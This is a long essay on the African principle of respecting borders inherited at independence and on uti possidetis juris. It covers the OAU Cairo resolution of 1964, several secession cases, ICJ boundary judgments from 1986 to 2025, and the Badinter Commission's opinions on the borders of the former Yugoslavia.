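They also mentioned "extra-African manoeuvres aimed at dividing African States", without naming anyone. Katanga was the obvious example. Tshombe was by then prime minister of the whole Congo, and the contemporary summary *Organization of African Unity* reports that several heads of state and ministers objected when he announced that he would attend the Cairo meeting.

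The third clause gives the reason for keeping the borders, which is that on the day of independence they "constitute a tangible reality". The leaders did not describe the borders as just, or even as legally valid.

In the fourth, they recalled that their ministers had set up a Committee of Eleven to study further ways of strengthening African unity. This was a small concession to the idea of a united continent. In another resolution at the same meeting, the leaders sent Ghana's proposal for a Union Government to the OAU's specialised commissions for study.

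The fifth clause calls for all disputes between African states to be settled peacefully and "within a strictly African framework". Somalia had threatened in February to take its case to the United Nations Security Council if the OAU failed. The OAU was also preparing its own Commission of Mediation, Conciliation and Arbitration. T. O. Elias, who chaired the drafting committee for its protocol, believed that the commission was a large part of the organisation's reason for existing (Cervenka 1974). In these early disputes, though, governments relied on special committees and on presidents willing to mediate.

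The introduction ends with a reminder that all members had already pledged to respect the principles in Article III, paragraph 3, of the Charter. The English text attributes this pledge to Article IV and the French text to Article VI. The French text is correct, because Article IV covers who may join.

In the first operative clause, the leaders reaffirmed those same principles. In the second, the one that governments and judges still cite, every member government promised to respect "the borders existing on their achievement of national independence".

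The leaders did not explain how to locate a disputed border or whether maps, decrees or possession should take priority. They also did not forbid neighbours to change a border by agreement. At the same meeting, they considered a border dispute between Ghana and Upper Volta. Relations were so bad that Upper Volta's president reportedly claimed Nkrumah had already chosen someone to replace him as president once he was assassinated. The leaders recommended only that the two presidents talk, on the basis of a statement Ghana's representative had made to the ministers.

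### How Somalia and Morocco dissented

Yusuf writes that Somalia and Morocco were the only countries to vote against the resolution. He may be right, but he gives no source, and the official text records neither a vote nor a reservation. The secretariat did sometimes include such details. In a footnote to another resolution, for example, it noted that the leaders voted separately on the site of the headquarters and chose Addis Ababa by acclamation.

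There is better evidence that the Moroccan and Somali governments opposed the principle. Morocco made a formal reservation when it joined the OAU, to preserve its territorial claims. A Paris journal printed the text in the spring of 1964, before the Cairo meeting, so the reservation concerned the Charter and cannot show how Morocco voted in July. The Somali National Assembly passed its own resolution on the subject in the autumn, shortly before the non-aligned countries met in Cairo and endorsed existing frontiers with some qualifications.

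Somalia and Morocco later formally accepted the principle by joining the African Union, Somalia at the start and Morocco in 2017. Article 4(b) of the Union's founding treaty of 2000 lists respect for the borders existing at independence among its principles.

### Whether this was uti possidetis juris

Lawyers usually treat the Cairo resolution as the moment when Africa adopted *uti possidetis juris*. The five judges in the Mali case took this view in 1986, holding that the principle was already implicit in the Charter's reference to territorial integrity and that the heads of state had "deliberately defined and stressed" it at Cairo. Another chamber of the court repeated the point in 2005, in a case between Benin and Niger, and cited Article 4(b) as recently recognising it.

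Yusuf, who is Somali, rejected this in 2013, when the court decided a border case between Burkina Faso and Niger. His simplest argument is that no official OAU or African Union document on boundary disputes mentions *uti possidetis juris*. African lawyers knew the Spanish American precedent well, so he concludes that the leaders deliberately made a rule of their own.

Yusuf also points out that most African borders differed from those the Spanish American rule was made for, which were limits inside one empire. He cites an estimate by the French geographer Michel Foucher that only about a quarter of African borders had been of this kind. Most of the rest came from treaties between colonial powers. Ethiopia and Liberia, which had never been colonies, had fixed their borders mainly through treaties with neighbouring colonial powers. Some other states had been trust territories, which foreign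 governments administered under agreements with the United Nations. The Spanish American rule was also meant mainly to stop foreign powers from occupying unclaimed land, and Africa had none in the 1960s.

On his reading, the leaders put the borders in a "holding pattern", in which each state must leave its neighbours' territory alone until the parties settle their dispute peacefully or closer African unity makes the matter less important. He compares this to the promise that European governments made at Helsinki in 1975 not to assault one another's frontiers. Such a promise rules out force but allows borders to change by consent. It gives a judge no basis for choosing between a colonial decree and a record of who collected the taxes. Some African states have agreed to apply *uti possidetis juris* to their shared border, but the rule then binds them because they chose it. He doubts that the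 leaders at Cairo meant to endorse colonial law as the source of their right to territory.

Yusuf takes the pledge to cover the post-independence territory of the states that came together in the OAU, including the results of votes and mergers. This avoids a practical difficulty with a more literal reading. Nigeria became independent in October 1960, and the northern part of the British Cameroons joined it in June 1961. If "the borders existing on their achievement of national independence" meant the exact lines on the day of independence, Nigeria would have to give this land back.

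Yusuf's argument about what the leaders wrote is stronger. The 1986 judges gave little reason for finding a Latin American doctrine in a text in which the leaders had avoided naming it. In the cases the judges were dealing with, however, the two readings lead to almost the same result. Mali and Upper Volta had promised to respect the border that existed in 1960, and the only one was a limit inside French West Africa, so they had to find out where France had put it. For the other three-quarters of African borders, the pledge adds a political commitment to treaties that the new states inherited anyway. The disagreement matters most for a government like Somalia's, which knew where the line was and thought it wrong. Under Yusuf's reading, such a government may keep asking peacefully for a change.

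### Secession and the pledge

The pledge binds governments and contains no reference to secession. African governments nevertheless treated it as a reason to oppose the break-up of any member state. Yusuf counts opposing such break-ups among the pledge's main purposes.

The first major test came in May 1967, when Nigeria's Eastern Region declared independence as Biafra after massacres of Igbo people in the north of the country. In September the OAU's heads of state condemned secession in any member state and called the war an internal Nigerian affair. Tanzania, Gabon, Ivory Coast and Zambia nevertheless recognised Biafra in 1968. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, who had proposed the Cairo resolution, argued that a state's unity had to rest on the consent of its people, and that Nigeria had lost the consent of the Igbo. Most African governments did not follow him, and Biafra surrendered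 in January 1970. Its borders were those of a colonial administrative region, but that counted for little without Nigeria's agreement to secession.

Eritrea had a stronger claim, because it had been a separate colony before Ethiopia annexed it, but for nearly three decades the OAU treated the Eritrean war as an internal Ethiopian matter. Eritrean fighters argued that they were defending a colonial border, as the OAU required. This argument persuaded few governments until the fighters won the war in 1991 and a new Ethiopian government, their former ally, agreed to a referendum. In April 1993 more than 99 per cent of voters chose independence, and the OAU accepted the result.

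South Sudan had never been a separate colony, although the British had governed it differently from the north. After a long civil war, Sudan's government agreed in 2005 to let southerners vote on independence, and nearly 99 per cent voted for it in January 2011. The parties adopted the provincial line of 1 January 1956, the day Sudan became independent, as the new border. This was close to *uti possidetis juris*, except that the critical date was Sudan's independence, not South Sudan's. The two countries still dispute the district of Abyei.

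A map of independence dates in the African Union's anniversary magazine includes Eritrea (1993) and South Sudan (2011) but not Somaliland. Somaliland, a former British protectorate, became independent on 26 June 1960 and united with the former Italian territory five days later to form Somalia. In May 1991, as the Somali state collapsed, Somaliland's leaders declared it independent again. It has governed itself since then and claims the protectorate's borders.

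Somaliland's supporters can cite the Cairo pledge, because Somaliland's border at independence was the British one. An African Union mission that visited in 2005 was sympathetic and described the case as historically unique. Somalia answers that the united republic joined the OAU, so the pledge protects its whole territory. Yusuf's reading of the pledge fits Somalia's argument better, and he gives the union of the two Somali territories as an example of colonies combining before the pledge applied.

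On 26 December 2025, Israel became the first United Nations member to recognise Somaliland. The chair of the African Union's Commission rejected the move and cited the OAU's decision of 1964. In January 2026 the union's Peace and Security Council called on Israel to revoke its recognition. Unlike Eritrea and South Sudan, Somaliland has not secured the agreement of the state it is leaving.

### Kenya's speech of February 2022

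On 21 February 2022 Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as states, and the United Nations Security Council met that night. Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, explained to the council why African governments had not tried to redraw their borders. He said that officials in London, Paris and Lisbon had drawn those borders with no regard for the peoples they divided, and that relatives still lived on both sides of every one. If Africans had pursued states of a single ethnicity, race or religion at independence, he said, they would still be fighting. He said they had instead settled for the borders they inherited, while continuing to work for the integration of the continent, "not because our borders satisfied us" but because they wanted something greater, built in peace.

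Like Keita at Addis Ababa, Kimani treated the acceptance of bad borders as a choice Africans had made, and like the leaders at Cairo, he paired it with a hope of closer unity. Kenya had also gained from that choice, because it kept the Northern Frontier District, most of whose people had wanted to join Somalia.

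## How judges locate an inherited border

Mali and Upper Volta promised in Cairo in 1964 to respect the border they had inherited from France. In December 1974 their armies fought over a strip of dry grazing land that each believed was on its side. To settle the dispute, someone had to work out where France had placed the border. Guatemala and Honduras had faced a similar problem forty years earlier, with much poorer records.

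### Guatemala and Honduras, 1933

The two governments sent their dispute to three arbitrators under Charles Evans Hughes, the chief justice of the United States. Their award of January 1933 is in the United Nations' *Reports of International Arbitral Awards*. The most valuable land was in the Motagua River valley, where rival American fruit companies had obtained banana concessions, one from each government. Both sides accepted the 1821 boundary but disagreed about whether royal decrees or actual control showed where it was.

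The arbitrators first asked what a colonial province could possess. Everything belonged to the king, so a province had only the administration he allowed it. A governor's acts didn't count if he had usurped part of the next province against the king's will. But the king could also show his will by letting something continue. If a province had openly governed a valley for years without objection from the Crown, the arbitrators were prepared to treat this as evidence that the valley belonged to it.

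There was too little evidence of either kind for much of the disputed territory. Some of it had been almost unexplored in 1821, and no official from either province had governed it. The arbitrators still had to fix a complete border. The treaty of 1930 also allowed them to depart from the 1821 line where one country had since acquired interests beyond it, and to award compensation. They therefore considered who had settled the land since independence, whether the settlers had come in good faith and without invading the other country's rights, and how the settled land related to the empty land around it. Although the two governments had agreed on the line of 1821, the final border partly followed settlement over the next hundred years.

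### What the judges decided in 1986, and what they added

In their agreement of September 1983, Mali and Upper Volta asked five judges "What is the line of the frontier" in a band of territory containing roughly 300 kilometres of undecided border. Neither government disputed uti possidetis, so the judges only had to apply it.

In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Frontier Dispute* (1986), the judges called *uti possidetis juris* a general principle, "logically connected with the phenomenon of the obtaining of independence, wherever it occurs". They said its obvious purpose was to prevent "the independence and stability of new States being endangered by fratricidal struggles provoked ...".

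The closing words matter because "administering power" is the usual term for a government that runs a colony or similar territory. Three paragraphs later the judges repeated the claim more narrowly, connecting the rule with "this form of decolonization wherever it occurs". They were explaining why a practice from Spanish America also applied in Africa, so "wherever" most naturally means "on whatever continent". Still, the first sentence refers to independence in general, and a lawyer who wants a wider rule can rely on that, as those advising on Yugoslavia did in 1992. The judges did not need to choose between the two readings, because the case concerned two former French colonies. Their remarks about other ways of becoming independent were therefore *obiter dicta*, remarks not needed for the decision, which later lawyers may find persuasive but need not follow.

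### Title and effectivités

The judges had to decide how to weigh documents against the conduct of colonial officials. Burkina Faso argued that conduct could support a title but never replace one. Mali agreed that conduct could not override the text of a treaty, but thought it essential where no text described the boundary. The judges answered by considering the possible combinations of documents and conduct, which an invented village can illustrate.

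If a decree placed a village in French Sudan and French Sudan's officials collected its taxes, the title (the decree) is consistent with the *effectivités* (the acts of administration), and the tax records only confirm the right that the decree created.

Now suppose that the decree placed the village in French Sudan but Upper Volta's officials collected the taxes. The judges would prefer the title, so the village would go to Mali. In this case, *uti possidetis juris* and *uti possidetis de facto* give opposite results.

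If there is no decree or other title, the tax records "must invariably be taken into consideration". A judge doesn't have to follow them, but probably will if there is no other evidence.

Finally, a decree may name the village without showing how far its land extends. The tax records can then play an "essential role in showing how the title is interpreted in practice". If Sudanese officials had also taxed the farms to the south, that would suggest the farms belonged to the village.

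This last combination is probably the most common in court, since governments have less reason to litigate over a clear decree. It also gives judges the most freedom, because they decide how clear the decree is, and that determines whether a tax collector was breaking it or showing what it meant.

The judges gave maps less weight than legal titles. A map that the colonial authorities had attached to a decree counted as part of the decree, but any other map could only support a conclusion that the judges had reached from other evidence. The parties could not find any of the attached maps.

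### From Order 2728 AP to the pool of Soum

On the western part of the disputed border, for example, the judges had to find the line as it stood in 1932, even though the countries became independent in 1960. When the French parliament re-established Upper Volta in 1947, it restored the boundaries of 5 September 1932 without describing them, and no other surviving text described the whole line.

The best description of this stretch dated from November 1935, when Upper Volta did not exist. In Order 2728 AP, the governor-general of French West Africa defined the limits of Mopti, a district of French Sudan. The eastern limit ran "markedly north-east", leaving five named villages to Mopti, then passed south of a pool called Toussougou and ended east of another called Kétiouaire. The land on the other side was mostly in the district of Ouahigouya, which had belonged to Upper Volta until France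 abolished the colony and would belong to it again from 1947.

One of the five villages was undoubtedly Malian, and Mali relied on the order to claim the other four. Burkina Faso replied that the governor-general had moved the line, and that parliament had cancelled the change in 1947 by restoring the 1932 borders. This was a serious argument, because mapmakers of the period put three of the four villages on Upper Volta's side.

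The judges concluded that the governor-general had only recorded an existing limit. He had called his order one "for the delimitation" of districts, whereas a 1932 order had announced a "territorial modification". An official list of place names from 1927 already put two of the villages in French Sudan. The maps were also suspect. Mopti's administrator had marked his district's limits on one for the drafters, but warned them that it was more than fifteen years old and contained many inaccuracies. The judges admitted that hardly any solution could reconcile all the evidence.

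The judges then had to find the places named in the order. Both governments agreed that the first disputed village, Dioulouna, was the modern Dionouga, but the order did not show how far south its land extended. In 1972 local people had told a joint commission about the track-building that colonial officials had required of them. Villagers from Dioulouna had built the track to about 10 kilometres south of their village, where it met the stretch built from the Burkinabe village of Diguel, about 7 kilometres to the south. The judges took the point where the two stretches met as a guide to where the officials had thought their districts ended.

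The distances added up to 17 kilometres, but the villages are only 13 kilometres apart. Mali reduced both figures in proportion, which put the meeting point 10 × 13/17, or about 7.65, kilometres from Dionouga. The judges settled on about 7.5 kilometres. They did not adopt Mali's preferred landmark, a mosque-shaped enclosure, because the tradition behind it went back to a meeting in about 1913 of which nobody could produce a written record.

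Two more of the villages may have disappeared since 1935. The judges held that this made no difference, because a border defined by a village doesn't move if the village disappears. But they could not determine how much land the villages had covered, so they drew the line 2 kilometres south of the settlements now on the same sites. Mali had asked for a line through a baobab tree that marked the limit of a village and the point where work on a track had stopped. The judges refused because the order didn't mention that village. Two sites 4 kilometres apart could have been the last village, Koubo, and the judges left both to Mali.

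The pools were harder to locate. Mali argued that Toussougou was part of a larger pool to the south-west, which would have moved the border south. The judges relied on a 1973 survey of water resources that showed two separate pools. They chose the smaller one and put the line 2.6 kilometres south of it. Nobody could find Kétiouaire, which was on none of the maps and which local people had never heard of. Mali suggested a fossil pool, but the judges considered it too far east.

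In the 1986 Frontier Dispute case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the judges ended one stretch of the border at Soum, a seasonal pool where herders from both countries watered their cattle. Local officials from both sides had met there in 1965 and agreed to divide the pool. Neither government had approved the agreement, so it was not binding, but the judges took it as evidence that both sides regarded Soum as a frontier pool. No colonial document showed whether the line ran north of the pool, south of it or through it, so the judges divided the pool equally, measured at its largest extent. They justified this as equity *infra legem*, which means using fairness to interpret the law without overriding it.

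The French order gave the general direction and the names, but the judges themselves chose the distances of 2 and 2.6 kilometres and divided the pool equally, so it is hard to describe the result simply as the line France left behind. The International Court of Justice left existing farming alone. Many villagers cultivated land far from home, sometimes across the border, and the judges noted that their task was to find the line, not to decide what became of land rights that crossed it. The two countries had already agreed in 1964 to preserve such rights according to local custom.

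### El Salvador and Honduras, 1992

El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war in 1969 and made peace in 1980, but they could not agree on six stretches of their land border or on the islands in the Gulf of Fonseca. They took both questions to the International Court of Justice, where another chamber of five judges explained in the *Case Concerning the Land, Island and Maritime Frontier Dispute* (1992) why colonial evidence is so often of little help. In a passage that Yusuf quotes, they called uti possidetis juris "essentially a retrospective principle", because it turns "administrative limits intended originally for quite other purposes" into international borders.

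Under Spanish rule, the limit between two provinces could be vague because it mattered for taxes and lawsuits, and the king could settle any quarrel between governors. After 1821 the same limit had to separate two states with their own armies, and the king could no longer settle their disputes. The judges added that Spanish colonial law might never have clearly fixed the boundaries in poor and thinly populated areas.

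Much of the evidence for the land border came from grants of common land to indigenous communities. Spanish officials had surveyed these commons to settle who could farm and graze there, and had no reason to think about a future frontier. The judges still used the grants, because an official normally acted within his own province, so his survey could show where the province ended. They treated the grants as evidence of how officials had governed, even though the documents were called titles.

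In the last of the six stretches, both governments accepted that the colonial boundary was the Goascorán River. El Salvador argued that the river had once reached the sea by a different route, and that the border still followed the abandoned bed. The judges rejected this as a new argument that did not fit the earlier history of the dispute. They relied on an eighteenth-century map and survey, and on what the two countries had said in past negotiations.

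For the islands, the International Court of Justice found the colonial evidence "fragmentary and ambiguous". The two governments had agreed that the judges could consider other evidence, so the judges looked at what the new states had done after independence, including which one had governed each island and whether the other had protested. On this basis they awarded El Tigre to Honduras, and Meanguera and its small neighbour Meanguerita to El Salvador.

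Mali and Burkina Faso had agreed to disregard anything either had done on the other's land after independence. In the Gulf of Fonseca dispute, such acts were the best evidence available. By relying on them, the judges came close to the approach of the arbitrators of 1933, although the judges presented the later conduct as a guide to the inherited position or as a sign that the neighbour had accepted it.

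### Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, 2025

On 19 May 2025 the court ruled on three small islands in Corisco Bay, off Central Africa, in waters that may contain oil. France had ruled Gabon, and Spain had ruled Equatorial Guinea. In August 1972 Gabonese soldiers took the largest island, Mbanié, from Equatorial Guinean troops, and Gabon had held it ever since.

Gabon based its claim to the island on the "Bata Convention", an agreement that it said the two presidents had made in 1974, rather than on its fifty years of occupation. If the agreement had been genuine and binding, it would have replaced whatever the colonial powers had left. But Gabon could produce only photocopies, and neither government consistently acted as though a treaty existed in the decades that followed. The judges held, by fourteen votes to one, that the document had no legal force.

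The remaining question was who held title to the islands when Spain withdrew in 1968. The judges found that Spain did, and that Equatorial Guinea had succeeded to that title. They did not need a decree naming the islands, because Spain had exercised authority there without challenge and both France and newly independent Gabon had accepted this. They also confirmed that a convention France and Spain signed in Paris in 1900 still governed the land border. Yusuf objected once more to deciding African disputes by colonial law.

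The ruling shows that title can rest largely on possession. Spain held title to the islands largely because it had governed them unopposed, and the judges preferred that title to a Gabonese occupation of more than fifty years mainly because of the dates. Spain's possession before 1968 helped to establish what Equatorial Guinea inherited, and Gabon's later occupation could not take that title away without Equatorial Guinea's consent.

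### What it takes to freeze a line

Uti possidetis juris depends on records of the old border. The administration of French West Africa left a large archive, but by 1986 it was scattered among several countries, and the judges warned that it might contain important papers they had never seen. They could fill gaps of a few kilometres because the surrounding documents limited where the border could run. In the 1933 arbitration, the records left a gap covering a whole region, and the arbitrators had to rely on later settlement to fill it. Changes made after independence also need records, as Gabon's case showed.

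An early critical date makes the records more trustworthy. The officials who described the limits of Mopti in 1935 were sometimes careless, but they weren't trying to win land for Mali or Burkina Faso. Once two governments know that a border is in dispute, each has a reason to send in tax collectors and print maps that support its claim. If the critical date falls before the dispute, judges can disregard most of that evidence.

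Even good records have gaps. In most lawsuits, a party that cannot prove its claim loses, but this rule cannot settle a border, because the land must fall on one side or the other even if neither party proves its claim. Mali wanted Burkina Faso to prove that the disputed villages had been Voltan, but the judges pointed out that Mali would equally have to prove that they had been Sudanese. Where other evidence was missing or too vague, the judges decided to use the line on a map that France's national mapping institute had published between 1958 and 1960. The mapmakers had asked district officials and village chiefs where the boundary ran, and they had no stake in a dispute between two future states.

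Both governments must also accept whoever applies these rules. After the fighting of 1974, Togo, Niger, Guinea and Senegal formed a commission to mediate between Mali and Upper Volta. Mali's president told a reporter that his government would comply even if the commission put the border through Bamako, Mali's capital. The commission's lawyers proposed a line in June 1975, but Mali refused to allow the flights needed to survey it. Mali later told the court that the president's remark was "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences", and the judges agreed that it had created no obligation.

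Fighting broke out again in December 1985, while the case was pending, and in January the judges ordered interim measures to stop it. Within days the two presidents agreed to withdraw their troops from the disputed area. The important difference from 1975 was that both governments had promised in advance to treat the judgment as final and to mark the border within a year. The judges' line divided the disputed land roughly in half, which must have made it easier to accept. According to Sovereign Limits' *Burkina Faso–Mali*, both countries accepted the ruling and a joint commission then marked the line on the ground.

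## The Badinter Commission and the borders of Yugoslavia

In January 1992 the five European judges of the Badinter Commission applied uti possidetis to Yugoslavia, citing the International Court of Justice's remark that the principle is connected with independence "wherever it occurs". Yugoslavia was a federation, not a colony, and nearly two million Serbs lived in the republics of Croatia and Bosnia-Herzegovina. Many of them did not want the boundaries between the republics to become international borders.

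### Six republics and two provinces

The republics were Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia-Herzegovina (Bosnia), Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia. Serbia contained two autonomous provinces, Vojvodina in the north and Kosovo in the south. Under the constitution of 1974 the provinces had their own seats in the federal presidency and most of the powers of a republic, until Serbia took those powers back in 1989 and 1990.

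The communist leadership settled the lines between the republics after the Second World War. According to *Post-Secession International Borders* (Radan, 2000), the party's inner circle did this without a treaty or even a legal act by a republic. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, called the lines "only an administrative division". Milovan Djilas, then one of his closest colleagues, later said that nobody had meant them to be international borders.

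The borders between the Yugoslav republics partly followed older lines. Much of Bosnia's outline went back to treaties between the Ottoman and Habsburg empires, and the border between Slovenia and Croatia mostly followed the limits of old Habsburg provinces. The Communist Party had more discretion over the border between Croatia and Serbia, where a commission under Milovan Djilas divided the ethnically mixed districts near the Danube in 1945.

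Few of Yugoslavia's internal borders separated one people from another. In the 1991 census about 580,000 people in Croatia, 12 per cent of the population, called themselves Serbs. Many lived in the Krajina, a belt of poor rural districts along the Bosnian border, and others in eastern Slavonia, next to Serbia. Bosnia had 4.4 million people, of whom about 44 per cent were Muslims (now called Bosniaks), 31 per cent Serbs and 17 per cent Croats. Macedonia had a large Albanian minority, and Albanians were a large majority in Kosovo. Only Slovenia's population was fairly uniform. While Yugoslavia lasted, Serbs in Croatia were citizens of the same state as Serbs in Serbia.

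### From June 1991 to April 1992

Slovenia held a referendum on independence in December 1990 and Croatia in May 1991, and both declared independence on 25 June 1991. The federal army fought the Slovenes for ten days and then largely gave up. The fighting spread in Croatia, where local Serbs had set up their own authorities and the army increasingly took their side. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, persuaded both republics to suspend their declarations for three months.

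During this pause, one EC government proposed discussing changes to the republics' borders. Most accounts attribute the proposal to the Netherlands, which had just taken over the Community's rotating presidency, and date it to 13 July, though Radan calls it Belgian. The Dutch pointed out that six independent states within the existing borders would contain large discontented minorities, and suggested that the republics might redraw the borders by agreement. The other governments rejected the idea later that month. They feared that reopening one border would encourage claims to many others, and they doubted that any border could separate such mixed populations.

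On 27 August the EC governments announced that they would never recognise frontier changes that the parties had not made peacefully and by agreement. *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia* (Craven 1996) describes this as a highly unusual commitment, because the frontiers were still internal lines within a single state. The same declaration set up a peace conference and an Arbitration Commission to advise it. Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary, chaired the conference.

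On 4 October the presidents of Serbia and Croatia and the federal defence minister met EC representatives in The Hague. The EC afterwards reported an agreement that any republic wanting independence could have it recognised at the end of negotiations, as part of a general settlement. The settlement would include a loose association of republics, protection for minorities, "possibly special status for certain areas", and no unilateral changes to borders. Four days later the suspension ran out, and Slovenia and Croatia confirmed their independence.

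Carrington then presented a draft convention that offered independence "within the existing borders, unless otherwise agreed" to the republics that wanted it. On 18 October five republics accepted the draft, but Serbia refused. Its president, Slobodan Milošević, argued that the plan would abolish Yugoslavia, which most Serbs wanted to keep because it held them together in one state.

The EC began recognising the republics before there was a settlement. On 16 December its foreign ministers invited them to apply for recognition within their existing borders, and four did. The EC recognised Slovenia and Croatia on 15 January 1992. Bosnia held a referendum at the end of February, which most Bosnian Serbs boycotted, and declared independence on 3 March. War had begun there by the time the EC recognised it on 6 April. Carrington later complained that early recognition had removed "the one real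 instrument" he had for keeping the parties in the negotiations.

### The five judges

The Arbitration Commission is usually named after its president, Robert Badinter, who headed France's Constitutional Council. The EC governments appointed him along with the presidents of the German and Italian constitutional courts. Yugoslavia's federal presidency was to name two more members but could not agree on any, so the first three chose the heads of the equivalent courts in Spain and Belgium. In *Selbstbestimmungsrecht der Völker contra uti possidetis?*, Simmler (1999) remarks that most of them were not known for work on international law, and suggests that this is why they relied so heavily on the International Court of Justice.

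Despite its name, the Arbitration Commission was an advisory body. In an arbitration, states agree to let judges of their choice settle a dispute and promise to obey the result. As Craven explains, the EC had created the Commission by a political decision, and the judges addressed their opinions to the conference, so nobody was bound by them. The judges worked from written submissions and refused requests for hearings. In practice their opinions usually carried great weight, but the EC did not always follow them. The Commission found that Macedonia met the EC's conditions for recognition, and had a reservation about Croatia's treatment of minorities. The EC recognised Croatia anyway and delayed recognising Macedonia because Greece objected to Macedonia's name.

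### Opinion 1: a state in dissolution

On 20 November 1991 Carrington sent the Commission three questions. The first, which came from his own conference, was whether the departing republics had seceded or the federation was breaking up. Serbia maintained that they had seceded and that Yugoslavia still existed without them. Others replied that it was breaking up and that all six republics were its equal successors.

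If Yugoslavia still existed, Serbia and Montenegro could keep its seat at the United Nations, and Yugoslavia could invoke its territorial integrity against the republics that were leaving.

The judges began from the principle that the existence of a state is a question of fact, and that a constitution is only one of the facts. A state needs a territory, a population and an organised political authority. They added that in a federation, this means the federal bodies must represent the members and have effective power. By then, four of the six republics had voted for independence or sovereignty in some form. The federal presidency, the parliament, the constitutional court and the army no longer represented all the members. Fighting had killed thousands of people, and neither the federal authorities nor those of the republics could make a ceasefire hold. On 29 November the judges concluded that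 Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution".

Bartoš thinks secession would have been a better description than dissolution. Yugoslavia lost 40 per cent of its territory and 45 per cent of its people, but states have survived such losses before, and Serbia had been a state before Yugoslavia existed. He also notes that the finding of dissolution was convenient for foreign governments, which could not be accused of interfering in the internal affairs of a state that no longer existed and could withhold recognition from Serbia and Montenegro to put pressure on them.

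Radan found another difficulty in the Commission's dates. In Opinion 11, of July 1993, the Commission held that Slovenia and Croatia had become states on 8 October 1991, but that the dissolution had begun on 29 November. If those dates are right, both republics left a state that was not yet dissolving, which is secession. However, 29 November was only the day the judges gave their first opinion, and the federal bodies had stopped working some time before. The inconsistency probably comes more from careless dating than from what happened in Yugoslavia.

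The distinction between dissolution and secession matters for borders because a state that dissolves leaves all of its territory to be divided, and the old internal lines offer a ready way to do it. After a secession, the old state still exists and can claim whatever the new one does not get. Canada's government relied on this difference in 1997, when it told Quebec's leaders that international law did not protect the province's borders if it seceded. It read the Yugoslav opinions as covering only dissolution. Five international lawyers whom Quebec consulted in 1992 had argued that the old lines should stand in either case.

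### Opinion 2: the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia

Serbia supplied the other two questions, which Carrington passed on. The first was whether the Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia, as one of Yugoslavia's "constituent peoples", had the right to self-determination. The phrase came from Yugoslav constitutional language, in which the Serbs were one of the nations that had formed the federation. Serb leaders did not accept that Serbs could become a minority because a republic had left.

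The judges observed that international law did not spell out everything that followed from the right to self-determination, but they held that the right could not, "whatever the circumstances", change the frontiers existing at independence unless the states concerned agreed. Under this rule, *uti possidetis juris*, the Krajina could not join Serbia without Croatia's agreement.

Within that limit, the Serbs were entitled to all the rights of minorities, including recognition of their identity. The judges also suggested that the republics might agree to let them choose their nationality. Pellet, in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*, thought this was the most promising part of the opinion. A Serb in Bosnia might declare himself a Serbian national and still vote in Bosnian local elections. Such an arrangement would give peoples some recognition without breaking up states. The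 Maastricht treaty was then separating European citizenship from nationality in a similar way.

The idea had little chance of working in early 1992. It depended on agreements between governments whose forces were fighting, or soon would be, and a Serb who feared the new Croatian police would not have felt much safer with a Serbian passport. Craven adds that the judges promised the Serbs every right that minorities had under international conventions, although no convention devoted specifically to minority rights existed yet.

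### Opinion 3: lines into frontiers

Serbia's second question was whether its boundaries with Croatia and Bosnia could "be regarded as frontiers in terms of public international law". The judges answered in four steps in an opinion of 11 January 1992.

The commission first held that the United Nations Charter and the Helsinki agreement of 1975 required everyone to respect Yugoslavia's outer frontiers, such as those with Italy and Hungary. It then held that the boundaries named in the question, and possibly those between other new neighbours, could change only "by agreement freely arrived at".

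In the third step, the judges held that the old internal boundaries "become frontiers protected by international law" unless the parties agreed otherwise. They derived this from respect for the territorial status quo and in particular from uti possidetis. They acknowledged that the rule had begun with decolonisation in America and Africa, but said it was now a general principle and quoted the 1986 judgment in the Mali case in support. They added that the principle applied "all the more readily" because Article 5 of the Yugoslav constitution forbade changes to a republic's territory or boundaries without its consent.

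Finally, the Commission held that changing a frontier or boundary by force had no legal effect. Serb forces then controlled more than a quarter of Croatia. Under this rule, that land still legally belonged to Croatia, however long Serb forces held it.

### Whether the law supported the opinion

Radan rejects every ground the judges gave. He argues that the principle of the territorial status quo applies to existing states. It protects Yugoslavia's border with Hungary, but it does not protect an internal boundary until that boundary has become an international border, yet the judges used the principle to show that this had happened.

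He also accuses them of cutting the 1986 passage short. They stopped quoting at "fratricidal struggles" and left out the closing words about the withdrawal of the "administering power". Bartoš makes the same complaint. The text that Pellet prints marks the cut with dots, so the judges did not conceal it, but readers would not have known that the missing words pointed to decolonisation. Craven notes that François Luchaire, one of the five judges in the Mali case, had also warned in a separate opinion that decolonisation must not be confused with gaining independence in general.

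The British international lawyer Malcolm Shaw replied in *Peoples, Territorialism and Boundaries* (1997) that the court did not need to discuss how far the rule extended, but did so anyway, in broad terms and in the present tense, before turning to the facts of the case. He concludes that the judges saw a wider principle behind the rule on colonial borders. The purpose they gave for it, preventing wars over frontiers when one authority replaces another, makes as much sense in Europe as in Africa.

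Radan's reading of the 1986 judgment is stronger, since the judges were explaining how the rule had reached Africa. But Shaw's case does not depend entirely on his own reading. Courts often apply a principle from one set of facts to similar ones, and he argues that less proof than usual should be needed here because no existing rule prevented the extension. He also relies on what governments did afterwards in the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. No government recognised the states that Serbs declared in the Krajina and Bosnia. This practice is better evidence that a rule was emerging in the 1990s than that one existed in January 1992.

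The argument from the constitution was weaker. The Commission relied on the second and fourth paragraphs of Article 5, which protected the republics' territory and the boundaries between them. Radan points out that the first paragraph declared Yugoslavia's territory indivisible, and that the third required every republic and province to agree before its outer border could change. Slovenia's departure broke both rules, so Slovenia could hardly rely on the other two. Bartoš finds it illogical to rely on the constitution of a state that was ceasing to exist. The Commission might have answered that it cited the constitution only as extra support, as its phrase "all the more readily" suggests. But in Opinion 1 it had treated constitutional provisions as mere facts, so using this one to support a legal conclusion looks opportunistic.

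Radan's most original objection is that the Badinter Commission used uti possidetis, a method for finding borders, to decide a political dispute it was never meant to settle. In Spanish America and Africa, he argues, neighbours had already agreed that the colonial lines would be their borders, and needed the rule only to find them. The Yugoslav republics knew where their lines ran but disagreed about whether those lines should become frontiers.

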